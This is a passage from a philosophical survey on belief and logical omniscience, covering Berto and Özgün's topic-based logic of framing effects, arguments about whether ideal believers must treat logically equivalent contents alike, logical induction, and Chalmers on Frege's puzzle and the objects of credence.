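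We can now easily describe a doctor who explicitly believes that 90% of patients survive an operation but not that 10% die, because her list includes only the sentence about survival. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) takes a related approach to choices. It treats options as pieces of language, so it does not assume that a decision maker regards "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" as the same.

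The list can contain any sentences, so explicit belief need not obey any interesting logical rule. "John is tall and handsome" may be on the list while "John is handsome and tall" is not. This is acceptable if belief is a relation to sentences, but the distinction is too fine for those who, like Berto and Özgün, think belief is a relation to contents.

Conditions on the list can repair this. In one variant, a person is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of all the simple sentences it contains. Anyone who explicitly believes that John is tall and handsome then also explicitly believes that he is handsome and tall, and that he is tall. Berto and Özgün acknowledge that this is close to their own view, but object that it still mixes a theory about language with a theory about worlds and still leaves implicit belief omniscient. An ordinary person's memory does not contain every logical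 consequence of what is stored there, and it contains nothing about subjects she has no concept of.

### Adding a subject matter to truth conditions

Berto and Özgün build their logic on Berto's proposal that a content is a set of possible worlds together with a topic. Two contents are the same only if they have the same set of worlds and the same topic.

Lewis suggested in 1988 that a topic can be thought of as a question. The topic of how many stars there are, for example, sorts possible worlds into groups, such as those with no stars and those with one star. Stephen Yablo allowed the groups to overlap, because some questions have several correct answers, such as where to find a good Italian restaurant in Amsterdam. These accounts have the advantage of needing only possible worlds, but they have trouble with impossible contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no way of grouping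 possible worlds can distinguish "Hobbes squared the circle" from "Daniel Nolan squared the circle", because neither man squares the circle in any possible world.

Berto and Özgün therefore leave topics undefined and assume only that topics have parts and that any two combine into one, called their fusion. Mathematics, for example, has arithmetic as a part and overlaps with philosophy. Combining a topic with itself adds nothing, and the order makes no difference. As in Berto's account of negation, "not" adds no topic of its own. Neither do "and" and "or", so "John is tall and handsome" and "John is tall or handsome" are both about his height and looks. Berto's *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision* (2018) had already used this structure to describe people who revise their beliefs differently when told they have a 60% chance of succeeding than when told they have a 40% chance of failing.

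### Active and passive belief

The 2023 logic is meant for what psychologists call framing effects. For example, physicians tend to think that certain lung cancer patients should have surgery when told that it has a 90% one-month survival rate, but not when told that it has a 10% first-month mortality rate.

Berto and Özgün propose that a physician who hears about survival may simply not be thinking about mortality. They rule out some explanations that work in other cases. The physicians have the evidence they need, unlike someone who does not know that his neighbor John is Jack the Ripper. They have no hard calculation to do, and both sentences are easy to read. They also have the concept of mortality, whereas William III could not have believed that England would avoid nuclear war, because he had no concept of a nuclear weapon.

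Psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds a few items for use in the current task, from long-term memory, which stores what a person knows and believes. A belief is active when it is available in working memory. A belief is passive when it is in long-term memory, whether or not the person is using it, so every active belief is also passive in the formal logic.

The logic represents long-term memory as a finite number of memory cells. Each cell has a set of worlds O that it leaves open and a topic c. At any time, one of these cells is in working memory. The whole of long-term memory leaves open only the worlds that every cell leaves open, which we can call O*, and its topic c* is the fusion of the topics of all the cells. Let |A| be the set of worlds where A is true, and let t(A) be the topic of A, which is the fusion of the topics of the simple sentences in it. Then:

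- A person actively believes A if and only if A is true in every world in O, so that O ⊆ |A|, and t(A) is part of c.
- A person passively believes A if and only if A is true in every world in O*, so that O* ⊆ |A|, and t(A) is part of c*.

### A model of one physician

Suppose there are two worlds. In w₁, 90% of patients survive the first month and 10% die, and in w₂, 80% survive and 20% die. There are three basic topics (survival, mortality and particle physics) and their combinations. The physician has two memory cells, one with survival as its topic and one with mortality, and both leave open only w₁. Her long-term memory therefore leaves open only w₁ and covers both topics.

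| Sentence | True in | Topic | Active while she thinks about survival? | Active while she thinks about mortality? | Passive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The survival rate is 90% | w₁ | Survival | Yes | No | Yes |
| The mortality rate is 10% | w₁ | Mortality | No | Yes | Yes |
| The survival rate is 90% if and only if the mortality rate is 10% | w₁ and w₂ | Survival and mortality | No | No | Yes |
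| The survival rate is not 90% | w₂ | Survival | No | No | No |
| Baryons are hadrons with an odd number of valence quarks | w₁ and w₂ | Particle physics | No | No | No |

While she thinks about survival, she has enough information to conclude that the mortality rate is 10%, since that is true in the only world she leaves open. But she does not actively believe it, because mortality is not part of the topic of survival, even though she passively believes that the survival and mortality rates go together. The sentence about baryons is true in both worlds, but she doesn't believe it even passively, because she has no grasp of its topic.

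If a colleague reminds her that the two descriptions are equivalent, she needs a third cell that leaves w₁ open and covers both topics. She then actively believes both sentences about the rates. So the logic implies that this kind of framing disappears as soon as someone has both topics in mind. It does not by itself explain why thinking about survival makes surgery look better, since it does not represent what the physician wants.

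The model works because it treats the two sentences as simple and gives them different topics, which is disputable. If dying is just not surviving, and "not" adds no topic, then "The patient dies" has the same topic as "The patient survives". Lewis's account also gives them the same topic, because two worlds agree on the survival rate exactly when they agree on the mortality rate. Berto and Özgün rely on the observation that people can think about survival without thinking about mortality. That is plausible, but it could reflect how people associate ideas rather than what the sentences mean. The philosopher Igor Douven has complained that theories of this type include no criterion for when two simple sentences share a topic, and the model's result in this example depends on whether they do.

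Berto and Özgün want passive belief to allow for inconsistency, since people may store conflicting beliefs that they never think about together. But if two cells conflict, no world is left open by both, so O* is empty. Every sentence is then trivially true throughout O*, and the person passively believes everything about every topic she grasps. On this account, Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street would have made him passively believe that it ran in every direction. Lewis avoided this result by never pooling his fragments.

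### Rewordings that cannot change an attitude

If two sentences are true in the same worlds and have the same topic, the logic cannot separate them, and a person believes both or neither. This applies to each of these pairs:

- "John is tall and handsome" and "John is handsome and tall"
- "It is raining" and "It is raining and it is raining"
- "It is raining" and "It is not the case that it is not raining"
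- "It is not both windy and rainy" and "Either it is not windy or it is not rainy"

Some one-way inferences are also guaranteed. Anyone who believes that John is tall and handsome believes that he is tall, because the first belief is already partly about his height. Berto and Özgün cite Williamson's suggestion that knowing a conjunction may just be knowing its parts. But believing that apples are red does not guarantee believing that apples are red or Martians are hiding behind the International Space Station, because the disjunction brings in a new topic.

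People don't necessarily have the same attitude to two sentences just because the sentences are logically equivalent. The longer of the two equivalent sentences about Mary's ice cream is partly about John and his chips, so a person who isn't thinking about John can actively believe only the shorter one.

### Equivalents that are hard to recognize

Bjerring and Skipper, in *Hyperintensionality and Topicality*, object that topics cannot account for ignorance that comes from limited reasoning power. Any sentence has an extremely complicated equivalent built only from that sentence and words such as "not" and "and". The two are true in the same worlds and have the same topic, so the theory implies that anyone who believes one believes the other, even if no human could work out that they are equivalent. Bjerring and Skipper are criticizing Berto's book *Topics of Thought* (2022), but their objection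 also applies to the logic of 2023, which has the same rule about these words.

Watson's bet on a disguised contradiction about sun and wind is an example. Once he is thinking about sun and wind, the logic implies that he actively believes the contradiction's negation, so he should never be tempted by the bet. The same problem arises in mathematics. A mathematician who wonders whether Goldbach's conjecture is true is thinking about its topic, so if the conjecture is true in every possible world, the logic implies that she already believes it.

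Berto mentions one possible reply, Stalnaker's view that such ignorance is about words. Bjerring and Skipper answer that anyone with basic training in logic knows what the connectives mean and may still fail to see the equivalence. Adding fragments might help, but it would bring in fragmentation's existing difficulties.

Berto and Özgün can fairly reply that they never meant to model every failure of omniscience, since they set aside difficult calculations and hard-to-read sentences at the start. The objection therefore does not undermine their explanation of the physicians, but it does rule out topics as a complete answer to the granularity problem. A logic can treat reordered conjunctions alike and still be much too coarse to model what real people believe.

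Names cause a different difficulty. "Tully was a great orator" and "Cicero was a great orator" are both about the same man's oratory. As Bjerring and Skipper understand Berto, the sentences therefore share a topic as well as truth conditions, so anyone who believes one believes the other. Bjerring and Skipper suggest letting topics depend on the believer's information, so that the sentences differ in topic for someone who does not know that Tully is Cicero. Berto seems reluctant to do this. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, reproduces an abstract in which Berto and Özgün accept that the guise under which people meet a content often produces framing effects. Their logic is for cases where the content itself differs, so Lois would need a separate explanation.

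They also concede that word order and emphasis can influence people, and that logics based on sentences may describe such effects better. An online shopper who reads down a long list of results and buys the first satisfactory item might have bought something else if the items had been in another order. If we treat the list as a long conjunction, its order matters to her, although reordering a conjunction changes neither its truth conditions nor its topic. But Berto and Özgün require sameness of attitude only from people who have correctly parsed the sentences, and the shopper may not have read to the end. Someone who reads every item in both orders and still changes her mind is a harder case. The logic gives both lists the same content, so something else must explain the change.

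## Must an ideal believer treat logically equivalent contents alike?

Berto and Özgün's physicians miss an equivalence because they are not thinking about one of the topics. An ideal believer, who has no limits of memory, time or reasoning power, would not have this excuse. The usual theory of credences requires her to be equally confident in any two logically equivalent sentences. But the axioms of that theory include no condition about reasoning power, so they seem to require the same of everyone.

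### From the axioms to equal credence

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, gives the axioms of probability in an informal version. If cr(A) is a person's credence in A, then:

- cr(A) is never less than 0.
- If A is a logical truth, then cr(A) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, then cr(A or B) = cr(A) + cr(B).

Now suppose that A and B are logically equivalent.

1. A and not-B cannot both be true, and logic guarantees that one of them is. So cr(A) + cr(not-B) = 1.
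2. B and not-B cannot both be true, and logic guarantees that one of them is. So cr(B) + cr(not-B) = 1.
3. Therefore cr(A) = cr(B).

All logical truths are logically equivalent, since each is true whatever happens. So a person who gives equivalent contents equal credence, and who is certain that it is either raining or not raining, must be certain of every logical truth. If she is also never more confident of a conjunction than of one of its parts, she can't be more confident of A than of anything A entails, because when A entails C, A is equivalent to "A and C". It is therefore hard to require equal credence for all equivalent contents while rejecting logical omniscience as too demanding.

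### Losing 20 cents whatever happens

The best-known argument for the axioms is about betting. As Garber explains in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), a person's credences are coherent if no series of bets based on them would lose money in every possible state of the world. A theorem shows that coherent credences obey the axioms.

Let A be "It will not be both windy and rainy tomorrow" and B be "Either it will not be windy tomorrow or it will not be rainy". Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. To her, a bet that pays a dollar if A is true is worth 60 cents, and a bet that pays a dollar if B is true is worth 40 cents. So she is willing to buy a bet on A for 60 cents and sell a bet on B for 40 cents.

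| | Prices paid and received | Bet on A | Bet on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | −20 cents | +$1 | −$1 | −20 cents |
| A and B are both false | −20 cents | 0 | 0 | −20 cents |

Anyone who knows that the sentences are equivalent can take 20 cents from her without knowing anything about the weather. This shows that something is wrong with the combination of prices, but not which price is wrong.

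The argument assumes that she sees, or at least ought to see, that the two bets are the same. If she did see this, she would presumably refuse one of them, so the argument doesn't show that she is willing to pay 20 cents for nothing. If she doesn't see it, she may leave open a third possibility, that A is true and B is false, in which case she would win 80 cents. She is certain to lose only if we exclude this possibility. Suppose she gives it a credence of 0.2 and rules out that A is false and B is true. Her expected gain is then 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 20 = 0 cents, so the pair of bets looks fair to her.

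The same thing happens if we replace money with accuracy. We can measure how inaccurate a credence is by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If A and B are both true, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 have a total inaccuracy of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and the total is the same if both are false. Credences of 0.5 in each total only 0.5 in either case, so evening out her credences would make her more accurate in both. But if A is true and B is false, her original credences total only 0.32. Until she rules that case out, she has no guarantee that changing her credences would make her more accurate.

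A bookmaker could also take 20 cents from Lois with bets on Superman and Clark Kent, even though she couldn't work out by logic alone that they are the same person. Defenders of logical omniscience therefore need to explain why failing to see a logical connection is irrational when failing to know an ordinary fact is not.

### The case for omniscience as an ideal

Many people treat logical omniscience as a harmless simplification in the theory of credences. They think that rationality doesn't require it but that we can safely ignore the error, as ecologists do when they model a population as varying continuously although animals come in whole numbers. Smithies thinks that ideal rationality does require logical omniscience.

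In 1993 the philosopher Richard Foley objected that this argument proves too much. We could come closer to knowing all the logical truths, but we could also come closer to knowing all other truths. If falling short of logical omniscience is a departure from ideal rationality, then falling short of omniscience about the world should be one too, and nobody thinks it is.

David Christensen answered in 2004 with the example of two people, Kelly and Cherry, who both fail to believe that Kelly is in danger. Kelly knows that a grizzly bear cub is close to her and that such cubs put everyone around them at risk, but she never concludes that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that grizzly cubs mean danger, but she has no idea that Kelly is near one. Only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argued that removing every mistake of Kelly's kind would eventually lead to logical omniscience, whereas no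 amount of good reasoning would tell Cherry where Kelly is.

Smithies also considers deception by an evil demon. If the demon gave us misleading experiences of the world, we could be wrong about almost everything and still be rational. But if he made contradictions seem true, and made conjunctions seem false when both their parts are true, it would be odd to call us perfectly rational and merely misinformed. Smithies argues that the cases differ because our justification for beliefs about the world comes from experience, which can mislead us, while our justification for believing a logical truth comes from that truth itself. On this account, everyone already has conclusive justification for believing every logical truth, and working through a proof only enables a person to use it.

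This explanation has the odd consequence that a person who has proved a theorem and a person who guesses that it is true have equally good justification for believing it. Smithies says that they differ in how they reason, so only the one who proved it believes it in a justified way.

The examples are convincing, but they involve very easy inferences. Kelly missed one step between two things she knew. A person who hasn't drawn a conclusion that takes a thousand steps to derive from her beliefs may not have made any mistake, since everyone has to stop reasoning somewhere. Christensen's argument makes it plausible that a believer without limits would be logically omniscient, but it doesn't show that everyone who falls short has reasoned badly.

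### Requirements that nobody can meet

No human being could be logically omniscient. There are infinitely many logical truths, and some are too long for anyone to read. Even if we limit the requirement to sentences that a person understands, she may be unable to tell whether some of them are logical truths. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program, however fast the computer, can decide for every sentence of ordinary predicate logic whether it is a logical truth.

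If we ought to do only what we can do, then rationality does not seem to require omniscience. Smithies replies that people can be irrational without being able to help it. Someone with Capgras delusion, who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife, may be unable to give up the belief. We also judge chess players by a standard of perfect play that nobody can reach. As Christensen put it in 2004, "we need not grade on effort." Smithies accepts that we shouldn't blame people for missing an unattainable standard, and distinguishes a sense of "ought" that goes with praise and blame from one that doesn't.

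Another possible reply is that people need not believe all the consequences of their beliefs but are committed to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about this. First, it is not obvious why a finite person should be committed to infinitely many things just because they follow logically from what that person believes. Second, in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person with inconsistent beliefs would be committed to believing everything.

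Another problem is what to believe before doing a calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a person whose credences obey the probability axioms must be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garber found such results absurd. He thought that not knowing the smallest prime number above one million was no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

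Some credences about unknown digits are plainly better than others. In one of Schwarz's examples, a person says she is more confident that the 12th digit of pi is greater than 3 than that it is smaller. If she hasn't looked it up, this is sensible, since six of the ten digits are greater than 3 and only three are smaller. But the omniscient standard requires a credence of 0 or 1 in each claim, so it does not explain why her opinion is sensible.

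Smithies's explanation is that we come closer to the ideal by reasoning better, and that getting closer to the right credences by luck doesn't count. Suppose someone gives you a list of 50 logical truths and 50 logical falsehoods so complicated that you can do no better than chance at telling them apart. A lucky guesser might end up with exactly the credences an ideal believer would have, but it is more reasonable to have a credence of 0.5 in every sentence.

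In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) describes a logician who has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. She should still not bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct, because she knows she sometimes makes mistakes. Smithies says that ideal standards require her to take the bet, but that ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations, require her to refuse. He compares her to a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally the player would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit him, so the sensible thing is to leave the court.

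Ordinary standards, as Smithies describes them, don't require a person to have equal credences in two equivalent sentences if she cannot work out that they are equivalent. His critics would agree, but they disagree with him about whether the omniscient believer is the right model of perfection.

Christensen also raises a doubt here, because even a perfect reasoner might be uncertain whether she is perfect. Suppose reliable colleagues tell her that someone has put a drug in her coffee that makes people bad at logic without their noticing. They are wrong, but she has good reason to believe them. If she remains certain of her theorem, she seems to be ignoring evidence, and if she becomes less certain, she violates the axioms. Smithies thinks that such evidence can prevent people from using their justification for a logical belief but never weakens that justification. This is plausible for people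 like us, but it is hard to see what would prevent a perfect reasoner from using hers. If nothing does, she should apparently ignore her colleagues.

### Which logic would an ideal believer use?

Logicians disagree about which sentences are equivalent. Intuitionists, who think a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it, reject the inference from not-not-A to A. For them, the two sentences are not equivalent, and there is no general reason to have equal credences in them.

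The proof of equal credence also uses the principle that logic guarantees either B or not-B is true, which intuitionists reject. Intuitionists could still reach a similar result from the rule that credences must respect entailment, since equivalent sentences entail each other. So each logic can have its own version of the requirement, applied to different pairs of sentences.

Betting arguments cannot settle whether an ideal believer must treat logically equivalent contents alike. Whether a person loses money by having different credences in A and not-not-A depends on when each bet pays out. A classical bookmaker will always pay both bets or neither, but an intuitionist might pay on not-not-A and wait for a proof of A before paying on A.

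Defenders of omniscience can say that an ideal believer would know which logic is correct. But while Kelly overlooked a simple step, neither side in the dispute about double negation seems to have done so. It is therefore less clear that removing mistakes in reasoning would be enough to lead us to the correct logic.

### Hacking's more realistic probability

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed what he called a "slightly more realistic" theory of probability. On this theory, a person must be certain of a logical truth only if she knows that it is one. Her credence that one or the other of two sentences is true must equal the sum of her credences in each only if she knows that they cannot both be true.

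The proof of equal credence then fails at its first step unless she knows that exactly one of A and not-B must be true. In the betting example, she does not lose in every state she considers possible, because for all she knows A might be true and B false. The bookmaker who takes her 20 cents has used information she lacks, as he might if he had seen a better weather forecast.

Hacking's standard may be too lenient. If Kelly doesn't know that her danger follows from what she believes, the standard seems to excuse her, although she has obviously made a mistake. Elga and Rayo's idea that people should respect obvious steps among sentences they have in mind would help, but it is an additional requirement. Garber complains that proposals of this kind bring the difficult notion of knowledge into the theory and lose much of the theory's mathematical structure.

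Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the axioms until someone finds a proof doesn't settle what credences to have before then. A person who knows that a digit of pi cannot have two values could be 99% confident, for no reason, that a distant digit is a 7. Hacking's rules don't seem to forbid this, as long as her credences in the ten possible values add up to 1.

### Treating logical facts as things to learn

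Garber approached the problem through the history of science. In 1915 Albert Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Finding this explanation should have increased his confidence in the theory. But on the usual account, evidence e supports a hypothesis h only if cr(h | e), a person's credence in h given e, is higher than cr(h). If the person is already certain of e, the two credences are equal, so on this account old evidence can't support a new theory.

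According to Garber, Einstein discovered that his theory implied facts he already knew about Mercury. A logically omniscient person would have known of this implication from the start. To describe such discoveries, the theory of credences must let people be uncertain about whether one claim implies another.

He did this by scaling down the theory. He imagined a pocket calculator for one problem at a time, rather than a scientific robot with credences in every sentence of an ideal language. We enter the few sentences that concern us and treat each as if it had no inner structure. One of these sentences can be "h entails e". The possible states of the world are then all the ways of assigning "true" or "false" to the sentences. Since "h entails e" is false in some of these states, a person can have a credence of 0.3 in it and still be coherent.

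So far nothing connects the unit "h entails e" with entailment. Garber therefore adds the condition that

cr(B | A, and A entails B) = 1,

which means that anyone who supposes that A is true and that A entails B must be certain of B. He proves that some coherent credences meet this condition while giving almost every sentence of the form "A entails B" a value strictly between 0 and 1. The only exceptions are cases where A is a logical truth and B is a contradiction, even when we consider only the structure that the calculator can represent.

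A person can therefore have a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B even if a logician could prove that they are equivalent. If she then learns that each entails the other, by Garber's condition she must give credence 0 to A being true without B and to B being true without A. Her credences in A and B therefore become equal, at a value that depends on her earlier credences. On this theory, she revises her credences after learning an equivalence in the same way as after learning any other fact.

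But Garber's person is still logically omniscient about anything she can express with "and", "or" and "not" in her small language. If "it is sunny" and "it is windy" are among her units, she must give a credence of 0 to the long contradiction that Elga and Rayo's Watson was tempted to bet on. We could treat the whole contradiction as another unit, but then she could ignore how it relates to sun and wind.

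Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that neither Garber's solution to the problem of old evidence nor later ones like it can succeed, and that the ordinary theory of credences can solve the problem. If Howson is right, Einstein's case does not force us to give up omniscience. But people are still uncertain about logic in other cases, as when they wonder about a distant digit of pi.

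### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues describe how a computer program could have reasonable credences about mathematics before it has any proofs. They treat its credences as prices. Each day the program sets a price for every sentence, and at that price anyone can buy or sell a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process publishes theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

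A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares each day based on the prices so far. An efficient trader works out its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We measure a trader's performance by valuing its shares under every assignment of truth and falsity to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes the theorems published so far true. A trader exploits the market if these valuations can rise without limit but never fall below some fixed amount, so that it can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

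The program is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a program exists.

"Logical Induction" gives the example of a trader that compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. If the prices differ by d, it buys d shares of the cheaper one and sells d shares of the other. At prices of 40 and 60 cents, it buys a fifth of a share for 8 cents and sells a fifth of a share for 12 cents. The shares cancel out whether the sentence is true or false, so it keeps 4 cents. If the prices never changed, it would make 4 cents a day forever without risk. A logical inductor therefore can't maintain such a difference. If two sentences need a proof to show they are equivalent, a trader can wait until the equivalence is proved and then make the same trades.

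Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence approaches a limit and that the limiting prices obey the axioms of probability. So if two sentences are provably equivalent, their prices approach the same limit, even if neither sentence can be proved or disproved.

On any particular day, however, the difference can be as large as you like. If prices of 40 and 60 cents lasted for a thousand days and then became equal, the double-negation trader would make only 40 dollars, which doesn't count as exploitation. We could change a logical inductor's prices in any way on any finite number of days, and it would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't imply that a person with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two equivalent sentences today has made a mistake.

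It does constrain prices across whole lists of sentences. If an efficient program produces an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the theorems take longer and longer to prove and each proof appears long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Similarly, for a list of equivalent pairs, the two prices in the nth pair on day n get closer together as n grows. And if the digits of pi really are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents, which is the sensible opinion that Hacking's rules permit but don't require.

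The main weakness of these results is that they give no useful limit on how long any of this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their program as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. Garber had already complained that an account that treats coherence only as a rational person's goal could give little guidance on what her beliefs should be like at any given time. Logical induction avoids much of this complaint because it specifies how a reasoner should learn, but someone who wants to know what to believe now could still make it. Logical induction also assumes classical logic, because only a classical valuation guarantees that a share in a sentence and a share in its double negation will cancel out.

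### Ideal, limited and minimal standards

These accounts set different standards for believers. An ideal believer has unlimited reasoning power, so it makes sense to expect her to recognize every equivalence. A rational but limited believer should draw easy conclusions from what she has in mind and have sensible opinions about what she hasn't worked out. Anyone who has beliefs at all, whether rational or not, must also meet a minimum standard.

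| Person | Ideal standard | Standard for limited believers | Minimum for having beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a credence of 0.1 that a distant digit of pi is a 7 | Falls short | Meets it | Meets it |
| Kelly, who does not realize that she is in danger | Falls short | Falls short | Meets it |
| The demon's victim, who thinks that contradictions are true | Falls short | Falls short | Unclear |

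Kelly clearly has beliefs, since her mistake is failing to combine two of them. The demon's victim is harder to classify. If she made bizarre claims about logic but still looked for an umbrella when she thought it was raining, we could reasonably credit her with ordinary beliefs about the weather. If she was as ready to deny that it was raining as to assert it, and neither answer was connected to what she did, it would be hard to say what she believed about the rain. So belief may require some logical order, but much less than the axioms of probability do.

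The betting argument can't show that someone with unequal credences in equivalent sentences has no beliefs. It assumes that a woman has a credence of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in an equivalent one, and concludes that this combination is faulty. If the inequality meant that she had no credences, she would have no reason to accept the bets, and there would be no combination to criticize.

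## May a logically perfect believer assign one fact different probabilities under two names?

A believer with unlimited reasoning power would see that a sentence and its double negation are equivalent, but she could not work out by reasoning alone that Hesperus is Phosphorus, which people discovered by studying the sky. If she lacks the astronomical evidence, she can be certain that Hesperus is Hesperus and have a credence of only 0.3 that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

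This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the objects and properties a belief is about fully determine its content. On that view, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls referentialism, the two sentences have the same content, so the believer has given one content two credences. In *Frege's puzzle and the objects of credence*, Chalmers (2011) argues that credences must therefore attach to something more fine-grained than that content. He mostly sets aside belief reports, where he thinks the debate has reached a stalemate, and asks what credences must attach to for the usual theory of evidence to work.

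### Evidence about Mr Hyde

Under conditionalization, the usual rule for learning, someone who learns e should set her new credence in h to cr(h | e), her old credence in h given e. Chalmers's argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that credences attach to contents, and that objects and properties alone determine those contents.
2. Then two sentences that differ only in using different names for one thing have the same content.
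3. So a person who doesn't know that the names belong to one thing will either give one content two credences, which breaks the probability axioms, or change her mind on evidence that should not move her.
4. But if she reasons perfectly, she need not make either mistake.
5. So credences attach to something finer.

Fitts (2014), in *Chalmers on the Objects of Credence*, distinguishes two versions of the complaint about the axioms. The axioms in their usual form require certainty only in logical truths, but the weaker version assumes that they require it in every necessary truth, including "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which is not a logical truth. The stronger version is that a credence function gives each content exactly one number, so someone with credences of 1 and 0.3 in the same content does not have a credence function.

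The complaint about learning is easiest to see with numbers, which Chalmers supplies in *Probability and Propositions*, a 2006 forerunner of his paper. Utterson does not know that Dr Jekyll is Mr Hyde. He knows that Jekyll has a certain trait P, but has no idea whether Jekyll has another trait, Q. He also knows that schizophrenia affects 1 in 10 people with P, 1 in 5 people with Q, and 9 in 10 people with both. So

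cr(Jekyll has schizophrenia) = 0.1, and

cr(Jekyll has schizophrenia | Jekyll has Q) = 0.9.

Utterson then meets Hyde and sees that he has Q. If "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" have the same content, he has just learned that Jekyll has Q, and by conditionalization he should raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia from 0.1 to 0.9. That would be absurd, because he has no reason to connect the two men. His credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia should stay at 0.1, and his credence that Hyde has it should be 0.2.

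With finer contents, the rule gives sensible results even if Utterson is slightly suspicious. Suppose his credence that Jekyll is Hyde is 0.05, and that seeing Hyde tells him nothing else about Jekyll. His credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia should then rise to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. The more likely he thinks it is that they are the same man, the more the evidence about Hyde should change his opinion of Jekyll.

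Chalmers's other main example is a successful piece of detective work. Between 1983 and 1988, someone using the name Wanda Tinasky, supposedly a bag lady living under a bridge, sent witty letters to newspapers in northern California. Many people suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon. In 1998 Don Foster, a professor of English, found that the letters closely resembled the writings of an obscure poet called Tom Hawkins. Chalmers simplifies the story by supposing that Foster began with a credence of 0.5 in each candidate, and thought the evidence he was to find had a probability of 0.99 if Tinasky was Hawkins and 0.01 if she was Pynchon. His new credence that Tinasky is Hawkins should then be

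(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99.

A referentialist who gives each content a single credence cannot accept this calculation. "Tinasky is Hawkins" would have the same content as "Tinasky is Tinasky", and Foster was certain of that content before he compared any texts, so evidence could not have made him more confident. The discovery that water is H₂O would raise the same problem.

### Would an ideal believer know every identity?

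A referentialist could reply that the theory of credence describes ideal believers, who would know that Jekyll is Hyde. After all, the theory already requires them to be certain of logical truths that no human could recognize.

Chalmers answers that Utterson's reasoning is not at fault. Even if he were perfectly logical, he would have no evidence that Jekyll is Hyde. Knowing every true identity would also require knowing everything else. If "Fred" names the truth value of "There is life on Mars", whatever that value is, then anyone who knew every true identity would know whether Fred is the value "true", and so whether there is life on Mars. The same method works for any sentence, so such a believer would never be uncertain and would have no need for a theory of uncertainty.

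A referentialist could also give up conditionalization, but the argument requires only a weak form of it that few theorists reject: if someone thinks e would make h more likely, learning e should raise her credence in h.

Alternatively, credences might attach to sentences instead of contents, since "Jekyll has Q" and "Hyde has Q" are different sentences. Chalmers objects that people can have credences without putting anything into words. In his example, Fred is in a room full of mirrors with three red balls, and sees what look like hundreds. He attends to one reflection on his left and one on his right and wonders whether they show the same ball. He can reasonably have a credence of about one third that they do, though he has no names for the balls and has not formulated a sentence. Credences might instead attach to sentences in an inner language of thought, but it would be surprising if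 probability theory depended on such a language existing.

### Scenarios that reasoning cannot rule out

In Chalmers's own theory, credences attach to sets of scenarios. A scenario is a complete way things might be that reasoning alone cannot rule out. Reasoning alone cannot rule out that the bright body in the evening sky and the one in the morning sky are two different planets. So there are scenarios in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus, even if Kripke is right that no possible world is like that. The perfect reasoner can give a total credence of 0.3 to the scenarios in which Hesperus is Phosphorus and 0.7 to the rest without violating the probability axioms.

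We decide whether "Tinasky is Hawkins" is true in a scenario by imagining that we give Foster a complete description of it, including his own place in it, in neutral words that avoid the names in question. In one scenario he could trace the letters to a man called Hawkins who wrote certain poems, and would conclude that Tinasky is Hawkins. In another he could trace them to the novelist who wrote *Gravity's Rainbow*, and would conclude that she is not. "Tinasky is Tinasky" is true in both. Foster does not need to use "Tinasky" as an abbreviation for any description, so Chalmers avoids Kripke's objections to the view that names are disguised descriptions. But he has to assume that a sufficiently full neutral description would settle every such question, which is controversial.

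A scenario must also specify who the believer is and what time it is. Suppose Zaphod Beeblebrox has a screen that shows him everything in the universe, including his exact twin in a duplicate galaxy. He points at each of the two on the screen, naming one Alpha and the other Beta. He knows every objective fact, but his credence in "I am Alpha" should be 0.5. Chalmers therefore usually treats scenarios as centered worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked person and time.

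Chalmers describes someone who looks down two tubes, one at each eye, and has two exactly similar experiences of a red ball. She knows that one ball is really orange, and she knows everything about the world and her place in it. Chalmers thinks she can still wonder of each ball "Is that red?", so the scenario must mark her experiences as well as her place in the world. Schwarz, in *Austin and Chalmers on two tubes cases*, doubts that the word "that" could pick out one ball in her thoughts if nothing distinguished the two experiences for her.

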